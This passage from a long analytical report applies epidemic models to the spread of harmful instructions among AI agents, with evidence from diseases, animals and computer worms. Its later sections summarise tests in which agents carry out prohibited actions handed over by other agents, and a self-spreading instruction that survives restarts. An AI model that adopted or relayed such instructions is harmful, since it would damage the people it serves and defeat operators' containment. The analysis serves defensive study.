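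They use the same example to compare two ways of vaccinating 80% of the population. Vaccinating everyone in 80% of the groups lowers R* from 900 to 180, because an outbreak in an unprotected group is as large as before. Vaccinating 80% of the members of every group lowers R* to 0.5, because the infection can no longer sustain itself inside any group. For an operator with many similar groups, this favours giving most agents in every group a protective prompt over protecting some groups completely. However, vaccinating evenly fails if just 1% of groups have only half their members vaccinated.

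### A leak in numbers

Take a fleet of 10,000 agents in 40 groups of 250. An infected agent infects 3 others inside its group and 0.01 elsewhere, and a seed that reaches a new group has a two-in-three chance of starting a large outbreak. Such an outbreak infects 94% of a group, or 235 agents. Together they infect 2.35 agents in other groups, and two thirds of those start large outbreaks:

R* = 0.94 × 250 × 0.01 × 2/3 ≈ 1.6.

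The outbreak can therefore spread from group to group. If the operator instead makes 200 groups of 50 and nothing else changes, a large outbreak infects 47 agents and R* is about 0.3. R* reaches the threshold of 1 at a group size of about 160. A more exact formula from Ball and colleagues, which also counts cases in outbreaks that die out early, changes both values of R* by less than 0.01.

With groups of 250, a widespread outbreak reaches about 62% of the groups, according to the size equation with R* in place of R0. It infects 94% of the agents in each of those groups, so in total it infects 59% of the fleet, or roughly 5,900 agents. About a third of seeds die out almost at once, a quarter spread through one or a few groups and then stop, and 42% lead to a widespread outbreak. With groups of 50 and the same R0 of 3.01, a seed that takes hold infects an average of 1/(1 − 0.31) ≈ 1.5 groups,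 or about 70 agents.

R* depends on the leak rate as well as group size. Halving the leak rate in the fleet with groups of 250 lowers R* to 0.8, which also contains the outbreak. But making groups smaller can raise the leak rate, because an agent in a small group may need more help from outside it. If dividing the fleet into groups of 50 raised the leak from 0.01 to more than about 0.03 infections per agent, R* would exceed 1 again.

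Small groups also lose their advantage if the leak comes from the group as a whole rather than from individual agents. Suppose every group publishes one weekly report that several other groups read. An outbreak of 47 agents may be almost as likely to contaminate the report as an outbreak of 235, so R* depends mainly on how many groups read it.

### How far to trust the threshold

The calculation assumes that agents mix evenly inside their group, that there are many groups of equal size, that leaks land in random groups, and that no agent catches the same infection twice. It also assumes that agents stay infected for widely varying lengths of time, which gives the two-in-three chance. If the operator resets every agent after the same interval, far fewer chains die out early, and a seed's chance of starting a large outbreak rises to 94%. R* for groups of 250 is then 2.2, and the threshold falls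 to about 113 agents.

Reinfection after a reset is a bigger problem. In the standard model that allows it, an infection with R0 = 3 eventually keeps two thirds of a group infected, or 33 agents in a group of 50. In the average time it takes to clear one agent, these 33 cause an average of 0.33 infections in other groups, of which 0.22 grow into outbreaks. After four or five such periods, the group has started an average of one outbreak in another group. So in this model, groups of 50 are safe only if someone cleans the whole group before then, instead of resetting agents one at a time while others reinfect them.

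Even when the assumptions hold, R* indicates only how likely a disease is to spread or persist. *The dynamics of disease in a metapopulation* explains that in finite populations, an R* above 1 permits long-term persistence after a large introduction but does not ensure that a small one will spread. In a very few of its simulations, the disease persisted even though R* was below 1, possibly because the simulations ended too soon or the formula left out some spatial effects.

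### Hubs, travellers and long-lasting infections

Random leaks are a convenient assumption, but some groups usually have far more links than others. Colizza and Vespignani (2008), in *Invasion threshold in heterogeneous metapopulation networks*, worked out what this does when infected individuals travel between groups, as people do between cities. For R0 slightly above 1, their R* is a product of the number of infected travellers, the chance that a traveller starts an outbreak, and a factor for the pattern of links:

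(⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩)/⟨k⟩².

Here k is the number of other groups a group is linked to, and the angle brackets denote averages over groups. If every group has four links, the factor is (16 − 4)/16 = 0.75. If 90% of groups have two links and 10% have 22, the average is still four, but the factor is (52 − 4)/16 = 3, so R* is four times as high. An operator who audits a partition by the average number of links per group could miss this difference. In a fleet of agents, the groups with the most links are likely to be those that serve all the others, such as one that reviews every group's code.

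Colizza and Vespignani used the result to explain why travel restrictions had done so little against global epidemics. With realistic figures for transport networks, city sizes and diseases, they found that cutting travel tenfold would not bring R* below 1. By their formula, raising R0 inside each city from 1.1 to 1.2 lowers the amount of travel needed for a global epidemic by a factor of more than three, because local outbreaks become larger and newly seeded outbreaks die out less often. Reducing R0 inside the groups therefore also makes leaks between them less dangerous.

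How long an infection lasts affects its spread between groups, separately from R0. Cross, Lloyd-Smith and colleagues (2005), in *Duelling timescales of host mixing and disease spread determine invasion of disease*, compared chronic and acute diseases with the same R0. The chronic diseases were more likely to invade a population divided into groups because they persisted longer in each group, which gave hosts more time to move. They concluded that R* predicts invasion better than R0 does. *Utility of R0 as a predictor of disease invasion in structured populations* (2007) adds that the infectious period, the group size and the supply of new susceptible members matter as much as local transmission rates.

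Two harmful instructions can have the same R0 but differ in how often they spread between groups. Suppose each infects three other agents on average, but the first lasts only until the end of an agent's session, while the second stays in its long-term memory for months. If the operator reassigns agents to new groups once a month without clearing their memories, the agents will often carry the second instruction into their new groups, but rarely the first.

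The spread between groups also depends on which members cross. In the 2009 influenza pandemic, children drove outbreaks within communities, while mainly adults carried the virus to new places. Apolloni and colleagues model two such classes. They find that if the less active class does most of the travelling, reducing contact between the classes is among the most efficient ways to lower R*, because the more active class otherwise keeps infecting the travellers. If the more active class does most of the travelling, an intermediate level of mixing between the classes gives the highest R*. The first case corresponds to a group of AI agents in which one less active agent sends out all the reports. Limiting what that agent reads from the most active agents in its group may protect other groups better than limiting how often it reports.

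### What a delay is worth

In the fleet with groups of 250, it takes an average of 150 infected agents to start one large outbreak elsewhere, so the operator has to shut an infected group down before it reaches 150 cases to keep R* below 1. While the infection is still tripling each round, the total number of cases in the group goes from 1 to 4, 13, 40 and 121. If the operator notices and shuts the group down at 40 cases, after three rounds of transmission, R* falls from 1.6 to 40 × 0.01 × 2/3 ≈ 0.27, and the outbreak stays contained. At 121 cases R* is 0.8, and it passes 1 soon afterwards.

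The operator has a little over four hours to act if each round of transmission takes an hour, and about a month if each round takes a week.

If the leak is ten times larger, at 0.1 infections in other groups per infected agent, R* is about 16. Nearly every group is hit, and the final share of infected agents is 94%, as it would be without a partition. The partition only slows the spread. An infected group needs about 15 cases before it starts an outbreak in another, so each crossing takes two or three rounds. An operator could use that time to warn groups that the infection has not reached, or to take a contaminated page offline. If nobody is monitoring the agents, the same ones are infected a few hours or days later.

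### When one source is not enough

All these calculations assume that a single infected agent can infect another. *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (Centola and Macy, 2007) calls this a simple contagion and contrasts it with a complex contagion, in which adoption requires contact with at least two different sources. Repeated exposure to the same source does not meet this requirement. The paper's examples include risky protests, unproven technologies and urban legends, which people may not believe until they hear them from several others. If each exposure infects with probability P, then E exposures infect with probability 1 − (1 − P)^E, but the contagion is still simple because one exposure may be enough.

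R0 is no longer much use here. If every agent needs contact with two infected agents to become infected, one infected agent in a clean population infects nobody and R0 is zero, but two infected agents close together may start a large outbreak. The next-generation matrix can't capture this effect either, because it adds up the effects of infected agents one at a time.

Tight groups can help a failure take hold when an agent must get it from more than one source to adopt it. Suppose 1,000 agents each read nine others, and an agent adopts a false claim when two of those nine assert it. If everyone reads nine agents at random, two seeds infect an average of only 0.07 others, because hardly anyone reads both. If the agents are in groups of ten and read everyone in their own group, two seeds in the same group immediately infect the other eight. If the group is sealed, the claim spreads no further.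 Two seeds placed at random would seldom share a group, so the danger comes mainly from an attacker who chooses where to place them or from a carrier that several members of one group read.

If agents adopt a claim only after hearing it from two sources, one link from the infected group to a clean one can't spread it, because the agent at the other end hears it from only one source. Three links are enough if two lead to the same agent and one leads to a second agent. The agent with two links adopts the claim, the second agent then hears it from that agent and from its own link, and everyone else in the group hears it from both. Centola and Macy call the number of links between two neighbourhoods the width of the bridge. They show that on a ring where each member is connected to its nearest neighbours, a contagion that needs *a* sources requires a width of *a*(*a* + 1)/2, which is 1 for one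 source, 3 for two and 6 for three.

They also simulated lattices of 40,000 members with eight neighbours each and replaced some local links with random ones. A few random links made a simple contagion spread much faster. When members adopted only after two of their eight neighbours had, a few random links didn't help, a moderate number did, and too many stopped the contagion by breaking up the local clusters that sustained it. The contagion went abruptly from almost certain success to almost certain failure.

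A partition that leaves some links open can therefore be worse than complete separation or uniform mixing. In *Optimal Network Modularity for Information Diffusion*, Nematzadeh, Ferrara and colleagues (2014) simulated 131,056 members in two equal communities, with an average of 20 links per member. A member adopted the information once more than 40% of its neighbours had. All the initial adopters were in one community. The researchers varied the share of links between communities but kept the total number of links fixed, so contacts were redirected rather than removed.

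When seeds made up 17% of the population and few links crossed between the communities, the behaviour filled only its home community. With an intermediate share of cross-links, it took hold at home and then spread through those links to fill both communities. When half of the links crossed, which is even mixing, it largely failed in both. Spreading to both communities required the fewest seeds when about 22% of links crossed. With 13% seeds, the behaviour could fill its home community but never the other, and with 10% it spread almost nowhere at any level of mixing.

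The seeds made up 17% of the population and were all in one community, so a third of that community had adopted the behaviour before it began to spread. One poisoned document would not normally cause this, but a faulty update to one group might. *Network Modularity Controls the Speed of Information Diffusion* (2019) finds that an intermediate degree of separation also gives the fastest spread in this type of model, and that the degree at which spread is fastest changes with the number of seeds. According to *Emergence of simple and complex contagion dynamics from weighted belief networks* (2023), an intermediate degree of separation is worst only for complex contagion.

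Centola and Macy's conclusion also depends on the threshold being strict. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) reaches the opposite conclusion, that long-range links speed up contagion, when members sometimes adopt with too few sources. Language models usually sample their outputs at random, so an operator should not count on a single link being harmless.

There is some direct evidence that language models can respond to numbers in this way. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, told a model how many of its ten peers had accepted a claim about the next day's temperature in Boston, then measured its probability of accepting the claim. The probability followed an S-shaped curve. For a plausible claim, it reached 50% with three expert peers but needed more than nine unreliable ones.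 Agents with a highly sceptical persona never accepted the claim, while credulous ones needed only one peer. The same model could therefore show simple contagion, complex contagion or immunity, depending on its prompt.

They then connected 30 agents in networks with the same average number of links. For claims near the tipping point, the final share of believers averaged 0.67 in clustered networks and 0.43 in nearly random ones. With a second model, the averages were 0.83 and 0.65. Both models were small, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and the prompt stated the number of believers. Agents that have to gather opinions from files and messages may count differently, in particular by mistaking one infected agent's claim in a report, a log and a wiki for three independent sources.

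*Bias Cascade* (2026) describes a simulated run with the opposite result. Two of 16 agents started with the behaviour, and each agent had four contacts. The behaviour spread to seven of the other 14 agents in the random network and four in the clustered one. In both networks, half of the agents that heard about the behaviour adopted it, but 14 heard about it in the random network and only eight in the clustered one, because the four agents linking the cluster to the rest declined to adopt it. One run is weak evidence about networks in general, but it illustrates why clustering can still contain a failure when reaching new agents matters more than reinforcing the message.

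Reinforcement also makes a failure harder to remove. Banerjee and Moghaddas kept adding agents that permanently believed the claim until the whole population accepted it, then gradually took that pressure away. The other agents still believed the claim. Establishing a claim took more pressure than sustaining it, and the difference was largest for the least plausible claims. Resetting one agent in such a group would return it to peers that all endorse the claim, so the operator would probably have to reset the whole group at once, which is easier when groups are small and separate.

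## Field and laboratory evidence from diseases, animal populations and computer networks

Epidemiologists can rarely divide a population at random and count who falls ill. Most of their evidence on separation comes from barriers that governments put up during epidemics and from models fitted to case counts. Ecologists and computer scientists can experiment more freely, but what spreads in their studies is often less like a human infection.

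### Two travel barriers

New Zealand came close to sealing off its whole population from COVID-19. Lomas, Chambers and Plank (2025), in *Modelling the interaction between ethnicity and infectious disease transmission dynamics*, report that the country had only about 30 cases per 100,000 people by August 2020. The virus spread very little in the community from May 2020 until January 2022, while international arrivals isolated in facilities at the border. The Omicron variant then spread from those facilities, and daily confirmed cases peaked at 24,226 on 25 February 2022, in a country of about five million people.

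The barrier therefore delayed a large outbreak by about twenty months but didn't prevent one. The delay was valuable because vaccines arrived in the meantime. By mid-February 2022, 58% of Māori and 84% of people in the European/Other group had received at least one dose. New Zealand also restricted contact inside the country, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay was due to the border.

A barrier put up late achieves much less. *The effect of travel restrictions on the spread of the 2019 novel coronavirus (COVID-19) outbreak* (Chinazzi and colleagues, 2020) fitted a model of travel between cities to early case data. It estimated that closing off Wuhan in January 2020 delayed the epidemic in the rest of mainland China by only three to five days, because travellers had already carried the virus to other cities. The estimated effect abroad was larger, with imported cases reduced by nearly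 80% until mid-February. The study also found that cutting travel to and from mainland China by 90% would do little unless transmission within communities fell by at least half. Colizza and Vespignani's formula for R*, the number of other groups that one infected group infects, is consistent with this finding.

### The dispute over vaccinated and unvaccinated people

During the pandemic, many governments barred unvaccinated people from restaurants, trains and other public places. *Impact of immune evasion, waning and boosting on dynamics of population mixing* (Fisman, Amoako and colleagues, 2024) updated a model of such separation that had drawn heavy criticism in 2022. In the 2022 model, 80% of people were vaccinated and R0 was 6. The vaccine made 80% of those who received it immune, and 20% of unvaccinated people were immune from an earlier infection. Separating the groups changed whom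 people met but not how many contacts each person had.

| Share infected during the epidemic | Even mixing | Strong preference for own group |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated people | 15% | 10% |
| Unvaccinated people | 62% | 79% |
| Everyone | 25% | 24% |

In a town of 1,000 people, separation would prevent about 40 infections among vaccinated people but cause about 34 more among unvaccinated people, so it would mostly shift the risk from one group to the other. The overall share infected was highest, at 27%, when separation was moderate.

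Completely separating vaccinated from unvaccinated people more than doubles the reproduction number, R, but hardly changes the total number of infections. With even mixing, 32% of the people whom an infected person meets are susceptible, so R at the start of the epidemic is 6 × 0.32 = 1.92. With complete separation, R is 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 among vaccinated people and 6 × 0.8 = 4.8 among unvaccinated people, and R for the whole population is the higher of the two, 4.8. The total hardly changes because the unvaccinated group is small and most of its susceptible members catch the disease even when the groups mix evenly, so a faster epidemic has few additional people to infect.

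Hickey and Rancourt (2023), in *Viral Respiratory Epidemic Modeling of Societal Segregation Based on Vaccination Status*, objected that separation changes how many contacts people have. Barring unvaccinated people from public places may reduce their contacts, while housing travellers together in quarantine may increase theirs. Hickey and Rancourt therefore let the contact rate of unvaccinated people in the 2022 model rise or fall as separation increased. For a virus with an R0 of 4.1, increasing separation steadily reduced infections among vaccinated people if it also greatly reduced unvaccinated people's contacts. If those contacts stayed the same or increased, moderate separation raised infections among vaccinated people, and only strong separation lowered them.

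With an R0 of 2.7, no epidemic occurred when vaccinated and unvaccinated people mixed evenly, but separating them could start one. The arithmetic is the same as for the busy and quiet agents. R is 2.7 × 0.32 ≈ 0.9 when the groups mix, but 2.7 × 0.8 ≈ 2.2 among unvaccinated people who meet only each other. Even if separation halved their contacts, their R would be about 1.1, so the infection could grow among them and spread to vaccinated people through whatever contact remained.

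The two sides' disagreement about separation depends on what happened to people's contacts, which neither side measured. Much of the public argument was about other assumptions. In letters to CMAJ, the Canadian medical journal that published the 2022 model, critics objected that the model set vaccine efficacy too high for the Omicron period, that it treated immunity as permanent, and that far more unvaccinated people had already been infected than the 20% it assumed. In *The authors respond to criticisms of their model parameters*, Fisman, Tuite and Amoako (2022) defended an efficacy of 70–80% but agreed that their model left out waning immunity.

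Another dispute concerned ψ, the share of vaccinated people's infections that came from unvaccinated people, divided by the share of their contacts that were with unvaccinated people. If unvaccinated people account for 10% of the contacts and 50% of the infections, ψ is 5. In the model, ψ rises as the groups separate, even when fewer infections cross between them, because the remaining contacts are with a more heavily infected group. Rancourt called the ratio nonsensical in a letter to CMAJ, since it counts contacts whether or not anyone involved is infectious. The modellers answered that ψ is high because infection is more common among unvaccinated people. A ratio like ψ would show how dangerous each remaining link between groups is, but it could rise while the partition was working. The number of infections that cross is a better measure of whether the partition works.

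In the 2024 model, the vaccine's initial efficacy was lowered to 40%, R0 was raised to 10, immunity waned and the simulation ran for ten years. Unvaccinated people had about 3.8 times the cumulative infection risk of vaccinated people, and this ratio hardly changed with the degree of separation. In the 2022 model, separation roughly doubled the ratio, from about 4 to 8. Several assumptions changed at once, but one plausible reason for the difference is that people in the newer model catch the disease repeatedly, so a group that escapes one wave is infected in a later one. *Correction* (Fisman, Amoako and colleagues, 2025) fixed the paper's definition of ψ and added competing interests that the publisher had left out. The journal's editors upheld the overall results.

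*A comparative study of compartmental models for COVID-19 transmission in Ontario, Canada* (Zhao and Wong, 2023) compared five models with Ontario's daily confirmed cases from January to June 2022. The 2022 vaccination model had the largest root mean square error, about 273,000 cases a day, against 1,610 for a basic model with no groups and 837 for the best model. But Zhao and Wong tuned those two models to the data and left the vaccination model at its published settings. The comparison shows that those settings did not describe Ontario in that period, but it does not test whether separating the groups would have helped.

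### Models fitted to real epidemics

Maier, Wiedermann and colleagues (2022), in *Germany’s fourth COVID-19 wave was mainly driven by the unvaccinated*, built a next-generation matrix for Germany in October and November 2021, when about 65% of people were vaccinated and R was about 1.2. In one scenario, the model closely matched the reported shares of symptomatic cases among vaccinated adolescents, adults and elderly people. They estimated that unvaccinated people caused 61–76% of new infections. Cutting transmission from unvaccinated people by 22–27% would have brought R down to 1. Cutting transmission from vaccinated people alone would have required a 43–73% reduction to get the same result.

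They then reduced contact between the two groups in the model. R fell if nobody replaced the lost contacts, but they warned that it could rise if unvaccinated people met each other more often instead. A simplified version of their model, which ignores age, shows the rough size of both effects. With a vaccine that prevents 60% of infections, complete separation lowers R from 1.2 to about 0.8 if nobody replaces the lost contacts and raises it to about 2.4 if people replace them all within their own group. R returns to 1.2 when people replace about a quarter of them. This break-even share is close to the 20% for the busy and quiet agents, though here the groups differ in vulnerability.

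These results are calculations about a separation that did not take place. Maier and colleagues took their contact patterns from a 2005 survey and cautioned against reading the results as advice to segregate people by vaccination status.

Lomas and colleagues fitted a model with four ethnic groups to New Zealand's first Omicron wave to estimate how much the groups kept to themselves. By mid-May 2022, reported cases ranged from 17% of Asian people to 31% of Pacific people. To estimate mixing, they assumed that people meet others at random within their own small census area. In the best fit, people reserved about 18% of their contacts for their own ethnic group and spread the rest according to each group's size and activity. An earlier study of New York City used a similar method and put the reserved share at 46%.

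This preference explained little of the difference in infections between the groups. When Lomas and colleagues set it to zero, the share of each group infected changed only slightly, but it changed a lot when they gave all groups the same transmission rate. They had estimated that rate to be 1.6 to 3.9 times as high for Pacific people as for people in the European/Other group, a difference they attribute to social conditions such as crowded housing and jobs that people cannot do from home.

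Their fitted values also show that a mild preference barely raises the reproduction number, R. If half of all infections were reported, R at the start of the wave was about 1.34 with the 18% preference and would have been 1.32 without it. Complete separation with redirected contacts would have raised it to about 2.1, the Pacific group's own value. Karlin's theorem predicts this steep rise as separation nears completion.

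The estimate by Lomas and colleagues relies on an assumed reporting rate for infections and does not account for age. They inferred contacts from where people live, so the data do not capture mixing at work or school. Other differences between the groups could also explain some of what they attributed to transmission rates.

### Animal groups

Many animals live in groups that have little contact with one another. Biologists measure this separation by modularity, which is high when far more contacts fall inside subgroups than chance would produce. In *Unraveling the disease consequences and mechanisms of modular structure*, Sah, Leu and colleagues (2017) examined the social networks of 43 species and simulated disease on artificial networks based on them. Modularity made little difference to the risk of disease until it was very high. Above that threshold, outbreaks infected fewer animals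 but lasted longer.

This is roughly what we would expect from R*. In the fleet of 10,000 agents in groups of 250, only one infection in 300 crossed between groups, yet that was enough for an outbreak to spread through most of the fleet. A network can look strongly divided and still have more cross-group contact than that. Sah and colleagues conclude that their work does not support the idea that modular structure always reduces the harm of disease in animal groups. They add that unless a population is highly subdivided, a model based on group size and differences in contact may be good enough.

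In *Fragmented social networks promote complex behavioural contagions over infectious disease spread*, Wijayatilake, Bansal and colleagues (2026) simulated how a disease and a behaviour spread through each of 580 observed networks from 65 species, including chickens, raccoons, cows and ants. The median network had 31 animals in three subgroups. Animals copied the behaviour mainly when most of their contacts already showed it. The researchers first adjusted the disease and the behaviour to spread equally fast on random networks, so that any difference would come from the social structure. They then measured how long each took to reach 75% of the animals.

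In networks with only a few subgroups, modularity had no clear effect on the spread of the disease or the behaviour. In networks with many small subgroups, higher modularity slowed the disease but sped up the spread of the behaviour. This fits the theory of complex contagion, in which adopting a behaviour requires repeated exposure, which close-knit groups provide.

The effect was small, however. Network structure and the type of contagion together accounted for about 14% of the variation in spreading time, and differences between species explained most of the rest. The simulated animals never recovered, so the study shows how fast contagion spreads but not whether separation makes an outbreak smaller. Of the 580 networks, 221 came from one species of ant, but leaving it out did not change the direction of the results.

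### An experiment with springtails

Both of these studies only simulated the spread of disease. *Effects of network modularity on the spread of perturbation impact* (Gilarranz, 2017) describes an experiment with living springtails, tiny soil arthropods, kept in a network of linked habitats divided into modules. The researchers wiped out the population of one habitat and measured the effect on the others. In highly modular networks, the damage stayed within the module where it began. In a commentary published alongside the experiment, Sales-Pardo (2017) noted that ecologists had proposed this benefit in the 1970s but had lacked experimental evidence for it.

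The team also built a mathematical model of the system. In the model, more modular networks supported fewer springtails in total when there was no disturbance, but even a small local disturbance was enough for the protection from modularity to outweigh this loss.

The experiment supports using partitions, but against a different kind of failure from the one in the epidemic models. An empty habitat probably harms its neighbours by no longer sending them migrants, and that effect weakens with distance, whereas an infection can renew itself in every population it reaches and spread from there. The closest parallel among AI agents is a team that stops working and leaves others without the results they depend on. A partition might contain this kind of breakdown well but fail to stop a harmful instruction from spreading once it leaks through.

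### Viruses, worms and divided networks

In *Directed-Graph Epidemiological Models of Computer Viruses*, Kephart and White (1991) modelled machines as points on a network, with links showing which machines pass programs to which others. At the time, viruses spread largely on floppy disks between people who knew each other. Kephart and White found that epidemics are less likely and slower when sharing is sparse and local than when every machine is equally likely to share with any other. They also concluded that an imperfect defence can prevent widespread infection if it keeps the virus below the epidemic threshold.

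Distance gave no protection against Internet worms, because an infected machine could try any address in the world. In July 2001 the Code Red worm infected about 359,000 machines in under 14 hours. In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003) used simulations to find what defences would keep such a worm to 1% of vulnerable machines for a day. Defenders had to block each infected machine's address within about 20 minutes of its infection. If they instead filtered out the worm's own code, they had to begin within about two hours. Either defence also had to cover nearly all the paths between vulnerable machines.

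The 20-minute limit follows from the reproduction number, the average number of machines that each infected machine infects. An infected machine tried about ten random addresses a second, and roughly 360,000 of the internet's 4.3 billion addresses belonged to vulnerable machines, so early in the outbreak it infected about three others an hour. Blocking each infected machine within 20 minutes keeps the reproduction number below one. Filtering allows more time because it protects every machine behind the filter at once, however many machines are already infected.

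In June 2017, the fast-spreading program NotPetya entered the shipping company Maersk's poorly divided network. Greenberg (2018), in *The Untold Story of NotPetya, the Most Devastating Cyberattack in History*, reports that some of Maersk's IT staff had warned about insufficient segmentation, meaning too few barriers between parts of the network. Maersk later had to reinstall some 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers. It had about 150 copies of the system that controls access to its network, each meant to back up the others. The attack destroyed all of them except one in Ghana, which a power cut had disconnected beforehand.

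One company's luck shows why many copies are a poor safeguard if they are all connected, and why even one separate copy can determine how quickly an organisation recovers. A single case cannot show how much segmentation reduces damage in general.

### Which lessons carry over to agents

The vaccination models apply most directly to a fleet in which some agents have a protective system prompt and others do not. Like vaccinated people, protected agents absorb contacts that would otherwise spread the infection, but only while their protection lasts. If the operator relies on resets, which leave agents as susceptible as before, the ten-year model with waning immunity fits better. In that model, separation did little to change which group bore more of the risk.

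Agents are probably more likely than people to replace lost contacts, because an agent's task still has to be done, whereas someone barred from a restaurant may stay at home. The German calculation suggests that replacing a quarter of lost contacts can cancel the benefit, and software could replace that many within minutes of the partition.

The animal networks are about the size of many agent teams. The main finding from them, that moderate separation achieves little, depends only on infections being able to cross between groups. The finding about copied behaviour is less certain to apply, because it requires agents that adopt something only after most of their contacts have. In Banerjee and Moghaddas's experiments, whether agents did this depended on the prompt.

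Like computers, agents act quickly and many of them are identical, so the worm studies are the better guide to how fast an operator must react. They are less useful for working out what will stop the spread, because a filter could recognise Code Red by the nearly identical code in every copy, whereas agents may paraphrase what they pass on. Blocking infected agents works without recognising the text, but operators must start it sooner than they would filtering, and it leaves behind any files those agents have already written.

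## Epidemic models of AI agents, with shared memory as a carrier

In 2026 several research teams published epidemic models for AI agents. They mostly kept the standard equations, took adoption probabilities from experiments and assumed the contact rates. A partition works by changing contacts, so the models are more useful for identifying what an operator would need to measure than for predicting a particular partition's effect.

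### A next-generation matrix for agent sessions

Wu and colleagues model sessions rather than agents, because a harmful strategy is held in the context of one session. A session is susceptible while its context is clean, exposed once it receives unsafe work, and infected once it acts on that work or passes it on. It counts as recovered when it corrects itself or when someone resets or quarantines it. A recovered session can become susceptible again.

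Sessions can be of different types, for instance because they run different models. The number of cases that one infected session of type a causes among sessions of type b is

K_ba = (λ_ab / γ_a) × q_ab.

Here λ_ab is the rate at which the infected session hands its work to sessions of type b, γ_a is its recovery rate, and q_ab is the adoption probability. An infection lasts 1/γ_a on average, so λ_ab/γ_a is the average number of handoffs before it ends. If a session hands its work to two others an hour and recovers after three hours, it makes six handoffs. If one recipient in ten adopts the strategy, the session causes 0.6 new cases on average.

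Defences act on different factors. A partition lowers λ between groups, faster detection raises γ, and a protective prompt lowers q. Making agents less likely to invent a harmful strategy reduces the number of outbreaks but doesn't change K, so R0 stays the same.

If R0 is below 1, the expected number of infected sessions, including the seeds, is

1ᵀ(I − K)⁻¹v.

The vector v lists the seeds of each type, and I is the identity matrix. The formula adds the seeds, the cases they cause (Kv), the cases those cause (K²v) and so on, then sums over the types. With a single type it reduces to 1/(1 − R0).

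The research and coding agents in the earlier example had an R0 of 2. If their operator clears infected agents four times as fast, every entry of K falls to a quarter of its value and R0 falls to 0.5. An outbreak then infects an average of 1.7 agents if it starts with a research agent and 2.2 if it starts with a coding agent.

### What RogueHandoff-20 measured

RogueHandoff-20 is the name that Wu and colleagues give to their 20-scenario test of adoption. The scenarios range from incident response to customer refunds, and a protected log recorded whether the recipient carried out the prohibited action. The rates differed widely between the four models:

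| Recipient | Legitimate task | Direct harmful request | Unfinished unsafe work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

Each percentage comes from 20 runs, one per scenario. Zero harmful actions in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%, so the test is too small to show that harm on legitimate tasks is rare.

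If the percentages in the last column were adoption probabilities, R0 would reach 1 once an infected session handed its work to between 1.1 and 2.5 others before recovering. But they are only a rough substitute for adoption probabilities, because they leave out recipients that pass a plan on without acting on it and include recipients that act on it but might never pass it on.

Wu and colleagues found paths between supposedly separate evaluation runs, which show where contact is possible but not how often it happens. They did not measure how often sessions hand over work, how quickly sessions recover, or whether a strategy spreads over several hops.

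A single model wrote all the unsafe work, so the test gives adoption probabilities for only one column of the next-generation matrix, and calculating R0 requires every column. Models might adopt unsafe work more or less often if a different model wrote it.

Adoption also depended on how much of the unsafe work the recipient saw. GLM-5.3 Flash carried out the prohibited action in 5% of runs when it received about a quarter of the work, 20% with about half, 5% with about three quarters and 40% with all of it. DeepSeek V4 Flash never did so with partial work but did in 85% of runs with all of it. In all 60 partial runs, DeepSeek either timed out or left the task unresolved, so the absence of the prohibited action was not a sign of recovery. A single adoption probability may therefore be wrong for groups that exchange only excerpts or summaries.

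*Contagion Networks* (2026) estimates a whole matrix, but its entries measure a different kind of influence, which is how far an AI evaluator shifts the preferences of each agent it judges. The paper compares this matrix to a next-generation matrix and sets every diagonal entry to 1 to represent an agent that stays as it is. In a next-generation matrix, a diagonal entry of 1 would mean that each case causes one new case in its own group. With ones on the diagonal and no negative entries elsewhere, the spectral radius cannot fall below 1, so an operator cannot use the usual threshold to tell whether an influence will die out.

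### AgentWorm's projection

*AgentWorm* projects how a self-spreading instruction would move through 40,000 agents. Its adoption figures come from 450 trials on each of five models. A trial counted as a success if the agent stored the harmful content, acted on it after a restart and passed it on. The success rate ranged from 0.40 for Kimi-K2.5 to 0.84 for Minimax-M2.5.

The paper then assumes that every agent meets five others per interaction cycle, which gives 5 × 0.40 = 2.0 to 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 new infections per cycle. It doesn't specify the length of a cycle in hours or days.

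To find out whether cleaning can stop the spread, the paper divides a growth rate by a cleaning rate:

ln(1 + kp) / −ln(1 − c).

Here k is the number of contacts per cycle, p the success rate and c the share of infected agents that operators clean each cycle. The infection persists if the ratio is above 1. With five contacts per cycle and 5% of infected agents cleaned, the ratio is 21 to 32, depending on the model, and 95–97% of agents end up infected. If operators clean 50% instead, 37–58% of agents are infected at any time.

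The formula also gives the number of contacts at which the infection stops spreading. During a cycle the number of infected agents grows by a factor of 1 + kp, and cleaning then multiplies it by 1 − c. The infection dies out if the product of these factors is below 1, which means that k must be below c / [(1 − c)p]:

| Infected agents cleaned per cycle | Contact limit, least susceptible model | Contact limit, most susceptible model |
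|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 20% | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| 80% | 10 | 4.8 |

With 5% cleaning, stopping the infection requires that agents meet another agent only about once every eight cycles, even if they run the least susceptible model. Splitting an evenly mixing population into m equal groups leaves each agent with 5/m contacts per cycle, if the lost contacts are not replaced. With 5% cleaning, partitioning alone would therefore take 39 groups to stop the infection for the least susceptible model and 80 for the most susceptible. With 50% cleaning, it would take three and five groups, respectively.

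By the formula in *AgentWorm*, cleaning 67% of infected agents per cycle would stop the spread at five contacts for the least susceptible AI model, and cleaning 81% would stop it for the most susceptible. The paper concludes that cleaning frequency alone cannot prevent a large outbreak and that operators need controls that stop harmful content from persisting, which is too strong as a statement about its epidemic model. In practice, however, operators may not be able to find enough infected agents to reach those cleaning rates.

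The contact limits depend on when agents are cleaned, which an operator would have to check. In the formula, an agent can be cleaned in the same cycle in which it becomes infected. If cleaning reaches only agents infected in earlier cycles, the limits at 50% cleaning halve to 1.25 and 0.6 contacts.

The definition of success also matters, because an agent can pass harmful content on without carrying out the harmful action. When success meant only passing the content on, the rates were 0.55 to 0.95, which gives 2.75 to 4.75 infections per cycle. But the success rate may not hold at every hop. In chains of up to five hops, content travelled three hops on average when agents had to rewrite it and more than four when they could pass it on unchanged.

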